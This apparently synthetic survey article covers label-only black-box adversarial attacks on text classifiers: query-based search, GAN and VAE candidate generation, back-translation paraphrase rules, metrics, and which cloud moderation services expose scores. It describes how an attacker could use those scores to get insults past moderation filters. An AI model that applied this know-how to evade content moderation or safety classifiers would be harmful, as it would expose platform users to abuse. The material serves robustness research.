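# Label-only black-box attacks on text classifiers: generated candidates, search and the cost of missing probabilities

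## How a text attack works when it sees only the predicted label

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes. A sentiment classifier separates positive reviews from negative ones, a topic classifier files news items by subject, and a moderation classifier picks out abuse or spam. Most current classifiers are neural networks that compute a probability between 0 and 1 for each class. The class with the highest probability becomes the predicted label. The AWS documentation page *Sentiment* shows a sample output from Amazon's text-analysis service Comprehend with probabilities of 0.95 for positive, 0.03 for mixed, 0.01 for neutral and 0.01 for negative, so the predicted label is "positive".

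An adversarial attack changes a text so that a classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still give it the original label. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library of published attacks, gives a short example. A sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% probability. When "Spotless" replaces "Perfect", it labels the phrase negative with 100% probability. Spammers and harassers can use such changes, but researchers mostly run attacks to find out how brittle a classifier is and to train a more robust one.

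### What the attacker can see

The model under attack is called the victim classifier, and a changed text that the attacker may submit to it is called a candidate. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's architecture and parameters and can use them to compute gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and read the victim's outputs.

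*Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) divides black-box attacks by how much of the victim model's output the attacker uses. A score-based attacker sees the probability of every class (some papers call this the "soft-label" setting). A label-only attacker sees only the predicted class (papers also call this the "decision-based" or "hard-label" setting). A blind attacker makes candidates without using any output from the victim. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) also lists attackers who train their own stand-in model, attack it, and hope the same text fools the victim.

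An attack that needs only labels also works against a service that returns probabilities, because the attacker can ignore everything but the predicted label. It may use more queries than an attack that takes advantage of the probabilities.

### The adversarial condition

Let x be the original text, y its true label and f(x) the label that the victim classifier predicts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, a label-only method that substitutes words, write the condition for a changed text x′ as

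f(x′) ≠ f(x) = y

The equality on the right means that the victim model classified the original text correctly. Success rates usually leave out texts that it misclassified, since there is nothing to attack. The inequality on the left is the part that an attacker can check with a query.

The true label of x′ must also still be y, which the formula does not require. If the attacker replaces "perfect" with "dreadful", the predicted label will probably change, which satisfies the formula. But the classifier has made no mistake, because the true label has changed too. An adversarial sentence is a candidate that the classifier mislabels while its true label stays the same.

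No program can look up the true label of a sentence that nobody has labelled, so attacks fall back on a similarity function Sim(x, x′), which compares the two texts numerically. Liu and colleagues search for the misclassified text with the highest similarity to the original:

x* = argmax Sim(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) instead sets a minimum similarity and accepts a misclassified text if Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε. The attacker can then stop at the first success. Under the formula of Liu and colleagues, the attacker continues after the first success and uses the remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original. Both methods use the similarity score as a proxy for human judgement, and the two can differ.

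### Why an unchanged label gives the search no direction

Suppose that a change to a positive review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.98 to 0.70. The predicted label is the same as before. A score-based attacker can see that the change helped, and can turn the observation into a quantity to minimise. Moraffah and Liu use the following loss, in which p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_i that of any other class:

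L(x′) = max{0, log p_y(x′) − max over i ≠ y of log p_i(x′)}

The loss shrinks as the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score narrows, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. If two candidates both fail, the one with the smaller loss came closer to changing the predicted label.

When a candidate keeps the original label, a label-only attacker can't tell from the classifier's output how close it came to changing it. Maheshwary and colleagues write the label-only objective as Sim(x, x′) + δ, where δ is 0 if the classifier errs and −∞ if it does not. Every candidate that keeps the original label therefore scores −∞, however close it is to the decision boundary (the border between inputs that receive different labels).

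An attacker who sees only the predicted label cannot choose which words to change in the usual way. TextFooler, a well-known score-based attack, deletes each word in turn, records how much the predicted probability changes, and starts with the words whose deletion changed it most. Most deletions leave the label unchanged, so an attack that sees only labels cannot rank most of the words this way. Saxena notes a similar problem in choosing a replacement word. Unless a single swap changes the label, the attacker has no direct sign that one synonym is better than another.

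An attacker who sees only an image classifier's labels can locate its decision boundary by blending images, since an image is a grid of numbers. The attacker takes one image that the classifier labels correctly and another that it mislabels, queries an even blend of the two, and keeps halving the interval until the boundary is located almost exactly. Queries a tiny step away in various directions then reveal how the boundary slopes. This method does not work for text because two sentences cannot be averaged. There is no intermediate word to try between "perfect" and "spotless", and swapping one for the other took the classifier of Morris and colleagues from near-certainty of one label to near-certainty of the opposite.

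*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) describes label-only access as shifting the attack from continuous optimisation to combinatorial search, which makes limiting the number of queries the main design problem. Maheshwary and colleagues allow each word up to 50 synonyms, so a review with only six replaceable words can have 51⁶ versions, or about 17.6 billion, while experiments commonly allow 1,000 queries.

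The search becomes easier once the attacker has any misclassified text, even a clumsy one. Unlike the label, similarity to the original varies by degrees, and the attacker can compute it without querying the victim model. The attacker can therefore use similarity to guide the search and needs the label only to check that each more similar version is still misclassified.

### The generate-and-query loop

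Morris and colleagues build the attacks in their library from four parts, which they call the transformation, the constraints, the goal function and the search method. In a label-only attack the parts run in a loop:

1. The transformation produces candidates from the original text or from an earlier candidate.
2. The constraints remove unsuitable candidates, for example those with a grammatical error, a word of the wrong part of speech or a low similarity score. This step costs no queries.
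3. The attacker submits a surviving candidate and reads the label.
4. The goal function compares that label with the original one. The search method then either stops or decides what to try next, until the queries run out.

The library also stores every answer, so that a search which comes back to the same text need not query it again.

The following film review, its four rewrites and all the figures are invented for illustration. A label-only attacker would see this:

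| Text submitted | Label returned |
|---|---|
| Original: A warm, funny film with a perfect lead performance. | positive |
| 1. A warm, amusing film with a perfect lead performance. | positive |
| 2. A warm, funny film with a spotless lead performance. | positive |
| 3. The film is warm and funny, and the lead performance is perfect. | positive |
| 4. It is a warm, funny film without a single flaw in the lead performance. | negative |

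The attack succeeds on the fourth candidate, perhaps because the classifier gives too much weight to the word "flaw". The first three candidates all fail, and the attacker cannot tell from their labels which came closest. Suppose the hidden probability of "positive" was 0.98 for the original and 0.97, 0.56, 0.96 and 0.31 for the four candidates in order. The loss defined above falls from 3.9 for the original to 0.2 for candidate 2. A score-based attacker would see after the second query that "spotless" had nearly changed the label, keep it, and change one more word. The label-only attacker has no reason to prefer candidate 2 to candidates 1 and 3 and may never return to it. Access to probabilities does not guarantee faster success, since the effects of two changes to a sentence need not add up, so its value has to be measured in experiments.

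Candidates 1 and 2 are word substitutions. Each changes one word of the sentence, so a search can move from one candidate to the next by a single swap. Candidates 3 and 4 come from whole-sentence generation, in which a model writes a new sentence with the same content. The model may be a paraphrase model, a large language model or a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. Whole-sentence generation can produce constructions that synonym substitution cannot. According to Moraffah and Liu, its weakness is that the generated sentences have no defined relation to one another. Existing label-only attacks of this kind mostly accept or reject each sentence by its label before moving to the next.

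*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting* also wrongly claims that all earlier label-only attacks work on individual words. Moraffah and Liu list a GAN attack from 2017 and paraphrase attacks from 2018 and 2021 that generate whole sentences and use only the label. Maheshwary and colleagues had already cited the GAN attack as a predecessor.

### Measures and datasets

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack obtains a different label. Saxena instead subtracts the classifier's accuracy under attack from its original accuracy. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the first method gives a success rate of 75%, while Saxena's gives 60 percentage points.

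The query budget is the number of texts that the attacker may submit for one original. Liu and colleagues set it at 1,000, following earlier work, and the main attack of Moraffah and Liu also uses at most 1,000. A success rate is hard to interpret without the budget, because an attacker with more queries can try more candidates.

The perturbation rate is the share of words that differ from the original. Candidate 2 above changes one word in nine, a rate of 11%. The measure suits word substitution, but it is a poor guide to how much a reader would notice in a reordered sentence such as candidate 3.

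Semantic similarity is the cosine similarity between two sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes to represent what a sentence means. The usual network is the Universal Sentence Encoder, and values near 1 mean that it places the two texts close together. Perplexity measures fluency. A language model, often GPT-2, reads the text and assigns a probability to each of its N words (strictly, word pieces) given the ones before:

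perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Low perplexity means the model assigned the wording a high probability. A fluent sentence can have low perplexity and the wrong meaning, so perplexity complements similarity but cannot replace it.

The four word-substitution attacks that Liu and colleagues compare all begin with the same random replacement step, which determines whether a text's label can be flipped at all. All four therefore reduce a BERT classifier's accuracy to the same 1.0% on one set of film reviews, so they can be compared there only on similarity and perturbation rate, not success rate.

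A handful of public datasets recur in these experiments. The average lengths are those that Saxena reports.

- MR (Movie Review) holds short extracts from film reviews, about 20 words long, with the labels positive and negative.
- SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) also consists of sentences from film reviews, and most attack papers use its two-class version.
- Yelp contains customer reviews of businesses, again positive or negative.
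- IMDB contains full-length film reviews, about 215 words on average.
- AG News contains short news items in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology.
- SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) pairs two sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

Text length matters when comparing results, because two replaced words make up a tenth of an MR review but under 1% of an IMDB review.

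### Whether deployed services return only labels

Papers on label-only attacks usually justify the setting as realistic. Liu and colleagues write that most real services do not let users see confidence scores, and Maheshwary and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that scores are available. *LBA* (2026), which proposes an attack for small query budgets, repeats the claim. Moraffah and Liu, however, consider services that return probabilities the most common kind, and name Microsoft Azure as an example.

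Current documentation mostly supports Moraffah and Liu. Amazon Comprehend returns a score for each of its four sentiment classes along with the label. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* describes a service that gives a confidence between 0.00 and 1.00 for each of 16 categories, such as "Toxic" and "Insult". OpenAI's free moderation endpoint returns an overall true-or-false flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. These moderation scores are separate for each category and need not add up to 1, but they would guide a search just as well, because an attacker who wants an insult to pass can check whether a change lowers the "Insult" score.

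Some services return only a label. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which screens the input of AI systems for attempts to subvert their instructions, returns a field named "attackDetected" that is either true or false. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety gives more detail than a yes-or-no label but less than a probability. For text, Microsoft documents severity levels from 0 to 7, which the customer can reduce to 0, 2, 4 and 6. An attacker would see a drop from 6 to 4, but not a change within a level.

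The claim about most real services is therefore too strong, at least for the large providers that sell classification directly. It also seems inconsistent with the experiments, since Liu and colleagues tested their attack on Google Cloud's language service. Saxena had already reported in 2020 that the language services from Google, Amazon and Azure return confidence scores.

Saxena has a better argument for the label-only setting. A customer who buys a moderation service sees the scores, but someone who posts a comment on that customer's platform learns only whether the comment stayed up. An operator can also withhold scores without losing much, and has a reason to if scores make attacks easier. The usual limit of 1,000 queries per text then seems high, since each query would be another near-identical comment on a platform that can count them. Liu and colleagues had to limit each method to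 350 queries even as paying customers of Google and Alibaba.

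## Generating candidate sentences with a GAN

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) searched over vectors because, unlike sentences, vectors can be averaged. They trained a generative model that turns vectors into sentences, computed the vector for the original sentence, and tried nearby vectors until one produced a sentence that the victim classifier labelled differently. This is the 2017 GAN attack that Moraffah and Liu list among the label-only methods. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2018, and the attack also works on images.

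Zhao and colleagues wanted candidates that read naturally. An image looks the same after faint noise is added, but even the smallest edit to text changes a visible character or word. Earlier attacks that erased or replaced words directly often produced ungrammatical sentences. A model that has learned to write ordinary sentences should, in principle, keep producing them throughout the search.

### Training the generator

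The generator in a GAN takes a vector of random numbers, the latent code z, and outputs an artificial example. A second network, the critic, takes an example and outputs a score. Zhao and colleagues use a version called the Wasserstein GAN, which has this objective:

min over G, max over C: E[C(x)] − E[C(G(z))]

G is the generator, C the critic, x a real example, z a random code from a normal distribution, and E[…] an average. The critic is trained to increase the difference between its average scores for real and generated examples, and the generator is trained to reduce it. If the critic's score cannot change too steeply, the largest achievable difference measures how far the generated examples as a whole are from the real ones. Training is more stable with this objective than with the original GAN objective. It requires unlabelled text of the same kind as the original, but no access to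 the victim classifier.

Text complicates the training. Choosing a word from a vocabulary is a discrete step, and gradients from the critic cannot pass back through it to the generator. Zhao and colleagues therefore use an adversarially regularised autoencoder (ARAE), a model that another team had published the same year. Its encoder turns a sentence into a vector c, and its decoder turns c back into words. The GAN works only on these vectors:

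min over Enc and G, max over C: E[C(Enc(x))] − E[C(G(z))]

The generator turns the latent code z into an artificial sentence vector, and the critic compares it with the vectors c that the encoder computes from real sentences. Training adjusts the encoder and the generator to make the two kinds of vector alike, while a separate loss trains the encoder and decoder to reproduce each sentence. In this model, z has 100 numbers and c has 300. The encoder is a four-layer convolutional network, and the decoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that writes one word at a time.

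### The inverter

A generator runs from code to sentence, but an attack has to start from a given sentence and find its code. Zhao and colleagues train another network for this, the inverter I, after they have finished training the autoencoder and generator. Its loss for text is

min over I: E‖G(I(Enc(x))) − Enc(x)‖ + E[JSD(z, I(G(z)))]

The first term converts the vector of a real sentence to a latent code and back, then measures how much the vector has changed. The second term does the same in reverse, starting from a random latent code. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It keeps the inverter's codes in the normally distributed region on which the generator was trained. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review that covers mostly image attacks, compares this loss to the cycle-consistency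 loss of the image model CycleGAN, which also penalises differences between an input and its reconstruction.

With all the networks trained, the attacker makes a candidate as follows:

1. The encoder turns the original sentence x into the vector c.
2. The inverter turns c into the latent code z′.
3. The attacker adds a random noise vector to z′.
4. The generator turns the result into a new sentence vector.
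5. The decoder writes the sentence, and the attacker submits it.

Only the last step costs a query. If G(z) now stands for the whole path from latent code to sentence, the attack looks for

z* = argmin ‖z̃ − z′‖, subject to f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x)

and returns the sentence G(z*). This has the same form as the objective of Liu and colleagues in the previous section, with closeness between latent codes in place of a similarity score between texts.

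### Two ways to search the latent space

The appendix to the paper gives two search algorithms. Both read only labels. The simpler one, iterative stochastic search, works outward from the original:

1. Set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw N random noise vectors with lengths between r and r + Δr, generate a sentence from each and submit all N.
3. If any sentence receives a different label, return the one whose code is closest to z′.
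4. Otherwise, increase r by Δr and go back to step 2.

For text, Zhao and colleagues set N to 100 and Δr to 0.01. A first success at distance 0.12 therefore comes in the twelfth ring, after 12 × 100 = 1,200 queries for one original sentence. The budget of 1,000 queries common in later papers would run out at distance 0.10.

The search needs many queries because each failure provides little information. If 100 samples all leave the label unchanged, they don't indicate which direction to try, so the search moves outward by one step and draws new noise at random. A hundred samples also cover a ring in 100 dimensions very thinly, so the search can miss a mislabelled sentence in that ring.

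Hybrid shrinking search first draws N samples at distances between 0 and an upper limit. If any of them change the label, the distance of the closest one becomes the new upper limit, and the search samples again from 0 to there. If none do, the search raises the lower end of the range to the midpoint and samples the outer half more densely. For example, if the limit is 1 and the closest success in the first round is at 0.40, the second round covers distances from 0 to 0.40. If that round finds no success, the third covers 0.20 to 0.40. Once the range is narrower than Δr, the algorithm steps inward ring by ring from the closest success so far. It stops when a set number of consecutive rings contain no success or when it reaches the centre.

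Zhao and colleagues found this search about four times faster than the simple one, with similar results. They do not report query counts, but if queries fell in the same proportion, the 1,200 above would drop to about 300. The search is faster because it finds a misclassified sentence early, and the attacker can then look for others closer to the original.

### Is an adversary guaranteed?

As written in the pseudocode, either search can fail, although the paper claims that both "are guaranteed to find an adversary". The simple search stops only when it succeeds, so it would run forever if the victim classifier gave the same label to every sentence that the generator can write. The hybrid search always stops, because it has a largest radius and a limit on failed rings, but it has no sentence to return when no sample inside that radius changes the label.

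A successful search still gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest code that changes the label. If it finds a mislabelled sentence at distance 0.12, the nearest such code is at most 0.12 away.

The search can also succeed without finding an adversarial sentence. Far from z′, the generator produces sentences that have little to do with the original, and some of them should have a different label. The condition f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x) does not require the victim to have classified the original correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence pair from SNLI, the first sentence (the premise) is "The man walks among the large trees", the second (the hypothesis) is "The man is lost in the woods", and the true label is "neutral" (the hypothesis neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it). According to the paper's listing, the weakest classifier first predicts a contradiction. The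 search changes "in the woods" to "at the woods" and the prediction becomes neutral, so the algorithm records a successful attack even though the new prediction is correct.

### Results on textual entailment

The main text experiment uses the same task, known as textual entailment. Zhao and colleagues trained the generative model on SNLI sentences of up to 10 words. The attack rewrites only the hypothesis, not the premise. They attacked three classifiers: a single layer on top of averaged word vectors, an LSTM, and a TreeLSTM, which also uses the sentence's grammatical structure and was among the best models for the task at the time. They ran the hybrid search on 1,260 test sentences. The last column below is not from the paper and was calculated by applying the simple search's settings to each mean distance.

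| Victim classifier | Test accuracy | Mean latent distance | Share of sentences where this classifier needed the largest distance | Simple-search queries at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% | 1,200 |
| LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% | 1,400 |
| TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% | 2,600 |

The search had to go further for more accurate classifiers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this distance measures robustness and could rank classifiers without labelled test data. Three text classifiers are weak evidence for a ranking method, although Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern across 80 networks they trained to recognise handwritten digits.

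A larger distance may also mean that the search has changed the true label. A classifier that never made a mistake would keep its label until the sentence's meaning had changed that much, so the search would return a distant sentence that the classifier had labelled correctly. This seems to have happened in part with the TreeLSTM. For the man among the trees, the search produced "The man is lost in a bed", and the TreeLSTM changed its prediction from neutral to contradiction. This is a sensible answer, because a man walking among trees is not in a bed. Against the LSTM, the search found "The man is crying in the woods", which the LSTM also labelled a contradiction. This is an error, because a man can cry while he walks.

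The distance may still rank classifiers by accuracy in such cases, and Zhao and colleagues rely on this. They acknowledge that large changes can move a sentence into a different class, but reply that the classifiers concerned do require larger changes. This reply works for comparing classifiers, but a sentence with a new true label is no use to an attacker. The paper gives no attack success rate, so it does not show what share of the 1,260 searches ended in a genuine error.

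In a small pilot study, people judged adversarial hypotheses for 20 premise–hypothesis pairs, with one hypothesis against the LSTM and one against the TreeLSTM for each pair. Each question received four responses. Respondents judged 86% of the sentences against the LSTM to be grammatical and 81% to be similar to the original. For the TreeLSTM, the stronger classifier, these figures fell to 78% and 58%. Respondents were not asked whether the true label had stayed the same, which is the most important question for this task.

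### Probing a translation service

Zhao and colleagues also ran the search against Google Translate, as deployed on 15 October 2017. A translation system returns a sentence rather than a class, so they wrote probing functions that check whether the German output has some property, and used the yes-or-no result in place of the label.

Zhao and colleagues searched for English sentences whose German translation contains "stehen" ("stand"). Starting from "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk", they found "A man and woman stand on the bench". The translation is correct, and they suggest this kind of search as an aid for language learners. They also searched for English sentences with two verbs of which only one survives in German. One result was "People sitting in a living room eating", which Google Translate rendered with a compound noun meaning roughly "living-room meal", losing the information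 that the people are eating. From several such cases, Zhao and colleagues infer that the service often dropped an English verb ending in "-ing".

These examples show that a yes-or-no signal from a deployed system is enough to guide the search, and that the results depend heavily on the probe. The dropped-verb probe tests directly for an error, so a change of meaning does no harm, although it could spoil an attack on a classifier.

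### Conditional generation and what access it needs

Zhao's generator receives only a latent code, and the original sentence influences the output because the code comes from inverting that sentence. The model is not a conditional GAN in the usual sense, where the generator also receives a class label so that a user can request, say, a negative review. Nothing in Zhao's model represents the class, so the class can change when the code changes.

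*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2020) conditions the generator on the class. The generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes a text as a region of the latent space instead of a single point, so that codes drawn at random also decode into plausible text. The decoder receives the code and a vector for the desired class. After training, the attacker can pick "negative", draw a random code and obtain a new negative review without an original text. The aim is for the victim classifier to label that review positive.

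To get there, Ren and colleagues train the generator with three losses:

L = L_VAE + φ · L_adv + Σ L_disc

L_VAE trains the model to reconstruct its input accurately and regularizes the latent space. L_adv is small when the victim gives a high probability to the wrong class, and φ sets its weight. L_disc comes from discriminators, one per class, that learn to separate real texts of their class from generated ones. The generator is trained to fool them, which makes the generated "negative" reviews more like real negative reviews.

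The term L_adv requires gradients from the victim, which a label-only attacker does not have. Ren and colleagues hold the victim, a convolutional network called TextCNN, fixed and pass gradients through it into the generator, replacing the discrete choice of words with a smooth approximation to make this possible. The attack is therefore white-box during training, but the trained generator needs no queries and produces a text in about 0.014 seconds. An attacker who sees only labels would have to train against a stand-in model and hope that the texts also fool the real victim. Ren and colleagues did not test whether this works.

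The experiments show how much the access is worth. When Ren and colleagues set φ to 0, which leaves an ordinary VAE with no information about the victim, TextCNN mislabelled 10.3% of generated texts on a set of short Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 20.1% on IMDB. The full model reached 90.2% and 93.9%. They also trained a version without the discriminators and judged samples of 100 texts by hand for validity, meaning that a person would assign the intended class while the victim does not:

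| Dataset | Discriminators | Attack success rate | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | no | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB | yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB | no | 94.3% | 12% |

Without the discriminators, the attack has a slightly higher success rate but is almost useless. Ren and colleagues explain that the easiest way to get a "positive" review classified as negative is to write "bad" in it, which also changes its true label, and the success rate doesn't measure that change. Zhao's method has a critic that keeps sentences natural but no counterpart to the class discriminators.

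Fluency is still uneven. In one IMDB review, the model replaces "read the novel" with "love the book", which gives the ungrammatical "I love the book some years ago", though Ren and colleagues call the substitution fluent.

### Short sentences, poor reconstruction and drifting meaning

The most obvious of three weaknesses in Zhao's attack on text is sentence length. A model trained on sentences of up to 10 words cannot rewrite a 20-word extract from a film review, let alone a full IMDB review. A single vector of 300 numbers would have to encode every detail of the longer text for the decoder to recover.

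Reconstruction is imperfect even for short sentences. The original passes through the encoder, inverter, generator and decoder, and each can lose information, so the decoder may produce a different sentence even with no noise added. Because the search measures distance from z′ and not from the original text, a candidate at a very small latent distance can still differ considerably from the original. Zhao and colleagues note that the search depends on the inverter's accuracy, and they found that fine-tuning the inverted code for each input improved the results. They also had to balance the capacities of the generator, critic and inverter carefully to keep training from collapsing.

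The most serious problem is that nearby codes produce sentences that are similar in form but not in meaning. The paper lists sentences that the model generated around "A man playing an electric guitar on stage", including ones about a man playing an acoustic guitar, a man playing an accordion and a man "playing with an elephant". "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach" leads to sentences about dogs on a grassy field and a single dog on a trail. These sentences are all fluent, but each describes a different scene from the original. The GAN learned to produce likely sentences and was never rewarded during training for preserving meaning.

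How much this drift matters depends on the task. Swapping a beach for a field should make no difference to a topic classifier, but in entailment it can turn a true statement about the premise into a false one. Zhao and colleagues chose entailment, where drift does the most damage, and they acknowledge an "implicit assumption" that small changes in the code leave the class unchanged.

### Later tests of the attack

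Most later researchers have encountered the attack through OpenAttack, an open-source library of text attacks that includes a version with pretrained weights. This version differs from the one in the paper in ways that affect any result obtained with it.

It offers two modes, named after the datasets used for training. The SNLI mode broadly follows the paper. It cuts the original to ten tokens, inverts it, and tests 10 noisy codes per round. It doubles the range of the noise after each failed round and stops after six rounds, or 60 queries. This is far fewer than the paper's 100 queries per ring, but the search is also much coarser. The noise in the first round varies by up to 0.05 in each coordinate. If the codes have 100 coordinates, as in the paper, the noise typically has a length of about 0.05 × √(100/3) ≈ 0.29. The search therefore starts beyond the mean distance at which Zhao and colleagues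 fooled even the TreeLSTM, and it seldom tests the closest sentences.

The default mode, SST, passes the text through the autoencoder once with some noise, takes the most likely word at each position, cuts the output at the first full stop and submits the result. If that one query fails, the attack ends. This mode does not search the latent space or use the inverter or the generator. A programmer's comment in this part of the code reads "Something maybe wrong here". When a review has several sentences, the candidate still contains at most one, so the label may change simply because the rest of the text is missing.

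In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) used the library to attack 20 classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They took 100 texts from each of four review datasets (SST-2, IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Amazon product reviews) and ran six attacks. Two of these, the GAN attack and SCPN, generate whole sentences. SCPN is a paraphrase network that rewrites a sentence to fit a given syntactic pattern. The other four attacks change characters or words.

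The average success rate over all attacks was 52.7%. The word-substitution attacks TextFooler and PWWS did best, the GAN attack and the mainly character-level TextBugger did worst, and SCPN was in between. The GAN attack's results were also unstable, so Qin and colleagues averaged them over three runs. They then checked whether original texts that led to a successful attack on one classifier did so again on a second classifier fine-tuned from the first. The share that did was above 60% for SCPN but not for the GAN attack. An attack that depends on one or a few random draws would probably repeat poorly.

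Qin and colleagues interpret the low GAN success rate as a sign that the classifiers resist this kind of attack, which is doubtful. They do not state which mode they ran, but the default SST mode is more likely because all four datasets consist of reviews. If so, they tested a single noisy reconstruction, not the method of Zhao and colleagues. They also say that the generator learns to make the target model misclassify. That is true of Ren's generator and of AdvGAN, an image attack in the review by Wiyatno and colleagues that trains its generator on the target model's loss, but Zhao's generator receives no signal from the target model.

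The test texts are English reviews, but the 20 classifiers include one for Japanese sentiment and one that detects suicidal posts. A "wrong" prediction from such a model may have little to do with the attack. This affects the comparison between SCPN and the GAN less, since both faced the same classifiers, but it is still a comparison with one particular implementation.

### Whether text GANs are still in use

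Recent work uses the text GAN mainly as a baseline. Moraffah and Liu compare their score-based attack with OpenAttack's pretrained GAN and generate their own candidates with OPTIMUS, a large pretrained VAE. Zhao and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that a VAE could replace the GAN in their framework.

Newer label-only attacks on text use other methods. *LBA* and *PivotAttack* (2026) choose which words of the original to replace, and *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* uses language-model agents to rewrite the text. *Q-FAKER* (2025) still relies on a generative model but steers generation without querying the victim.

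Latent-space search has remained in use more for images than for text. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) lists attacks of this kind that use GANs or diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in steps. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) replaces random sampling with an evolutionary search, which builds each round's codes from the better ones of the previous round. Images suit the approach because a small step in the latent space usually makes a small visible change, whereas a few such steps in Zhao's text model turned a guitar into an elephant.

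## Generating candidates with paraphrase models

A paraphrase model rewrites a sentence in other words. Most such models are trained on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, unlike Zhao's GAN. An attacker can run a paraphrase model on the original text and submit its outputs to the classifier as candidates. The attacker then uses the returned labels to choose among the finished sentences, but the labels don't affect how the model generates them.

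### Translating into other languages and back

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for ordinary rewordings that cause a model to make errors. Their program translates the original sentence x into Portuguese and French. It then translates both versions back into English together, combining the two return translators' probabilities for each word. The idea is that two English sentences with the same translation probably have the same meaning. The output is a list of English sentences x′, each with a probability P(x′|x).

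These probabilities are not comparable between originals. If a sentence has many good paraphrases, they have to share the total probability, so each one gets little. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability that the original comes back unchanged:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

Suppose a paraphrase model returns one sentence unchanged with probability 0.02 and returns a certain paraphrase of it with probability 0.01. For another sentence, with fewer alternatives, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. The second paraphrase is 20 times as probable as the first, but both have a semantic score of 0.5.

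The program treats x′ as equivalent to x if S(x, x′) ≥ τ. To set τ, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers whether sample paraphrases kept the meaning, then chose the value that best separated accepted from rejected paraphrases, 0.0008. A paraphrase can therefore be up to 1,250 times less probable than the original and still count as equivalent.

The attack submits paraphrases until the prediction changes or the semantic score falls below τ. A paraphrase that scores at least τ and changes the prediction is a semantically equivalent adversary. One tested model answered multiple-choice questions about images, and its answer served as the class label. It answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" when "color" was changed to the British spelling "colour".

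Ribeiro and colleagues compared the program with crowd workers on 100 correctly classified sentences from film reviews. For each sentence, three workers each had ten attempts to change the label by rewording it, with immediate feedback. Other workers then judged whether the results kept their meaning. The program produced a valid adversary in 26% of the 300 comparisons and the workers in 25%. The rate rose to 33% when workers chose from the program's five best-scoring adversaries instead of writing their own, so the semantic score sometimes ranks a valid adversary in the top five but not first.

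The program's changes are also small. On the film reviews they averaged 9 character edits, while those of the workers, who often restructured the sentence, averaged 43. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that translation models tend to keep the original structure and are too inaccurate on long texts to paraphrase more than a sentence.

### From single successes to replacement rules

A successful paraphrase may point to a weakness that affects many other texts. To find such weaknesses, Ribeiro and colleagues turn each successful paraphrase into candidate rules of the form "replace a with c". If "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?", the shortest rule is What → Which. Other candidates include a neighbouring word, as in What color → Which color, or replace words with their part of speech, as in What NOUN → Which NOUN.

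It then discards any rule that gives an equivalent sentence less than 90% of the time. What → Which fails this test because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". From the remaining rules, the program selects a small set R that maximises

Σ over x of max over r ∈ R of S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x))

Here r(x) is sentence x after applying rule r, and SEA equals 1 if the changed sentence is a semantically equivalent adversary and 0 otherwise. Each sentence counts only once, through its best rule, so a rule that only repeats another's successes adds nothing. Finding the best set is impractical, but adding the rule that raises the total most at each step guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

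The sentiment classifier in these experiments was fastText, a simple model of single words and word pairs. Replacing "movie" with "film" made 2% of its correct predictions wrong, and replacing "is" with "was" made 4% wrong. Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a reading-group post on the paper, points out that these percentages do not show how often a rule applies. Replacing "color" with "colour" changed 2.2% of the image model's correct answers, but if only 2.2% of the questions contained "color", the rule would have worked every time.

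Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules of their own for each task. The same people then checked 20 of the program's rules and kept up to ten that they considered equivalent.

| Task | Correct predictions flipped by experts' rules | Flipped by accepted program rules | Minutes to write rules | Minutes to check program rules |
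|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 3.3% | 10.9% | 12.9 | 5.4 |
| Questions about images | 3.0% | 14.2% | 16.9 | 10.1 |

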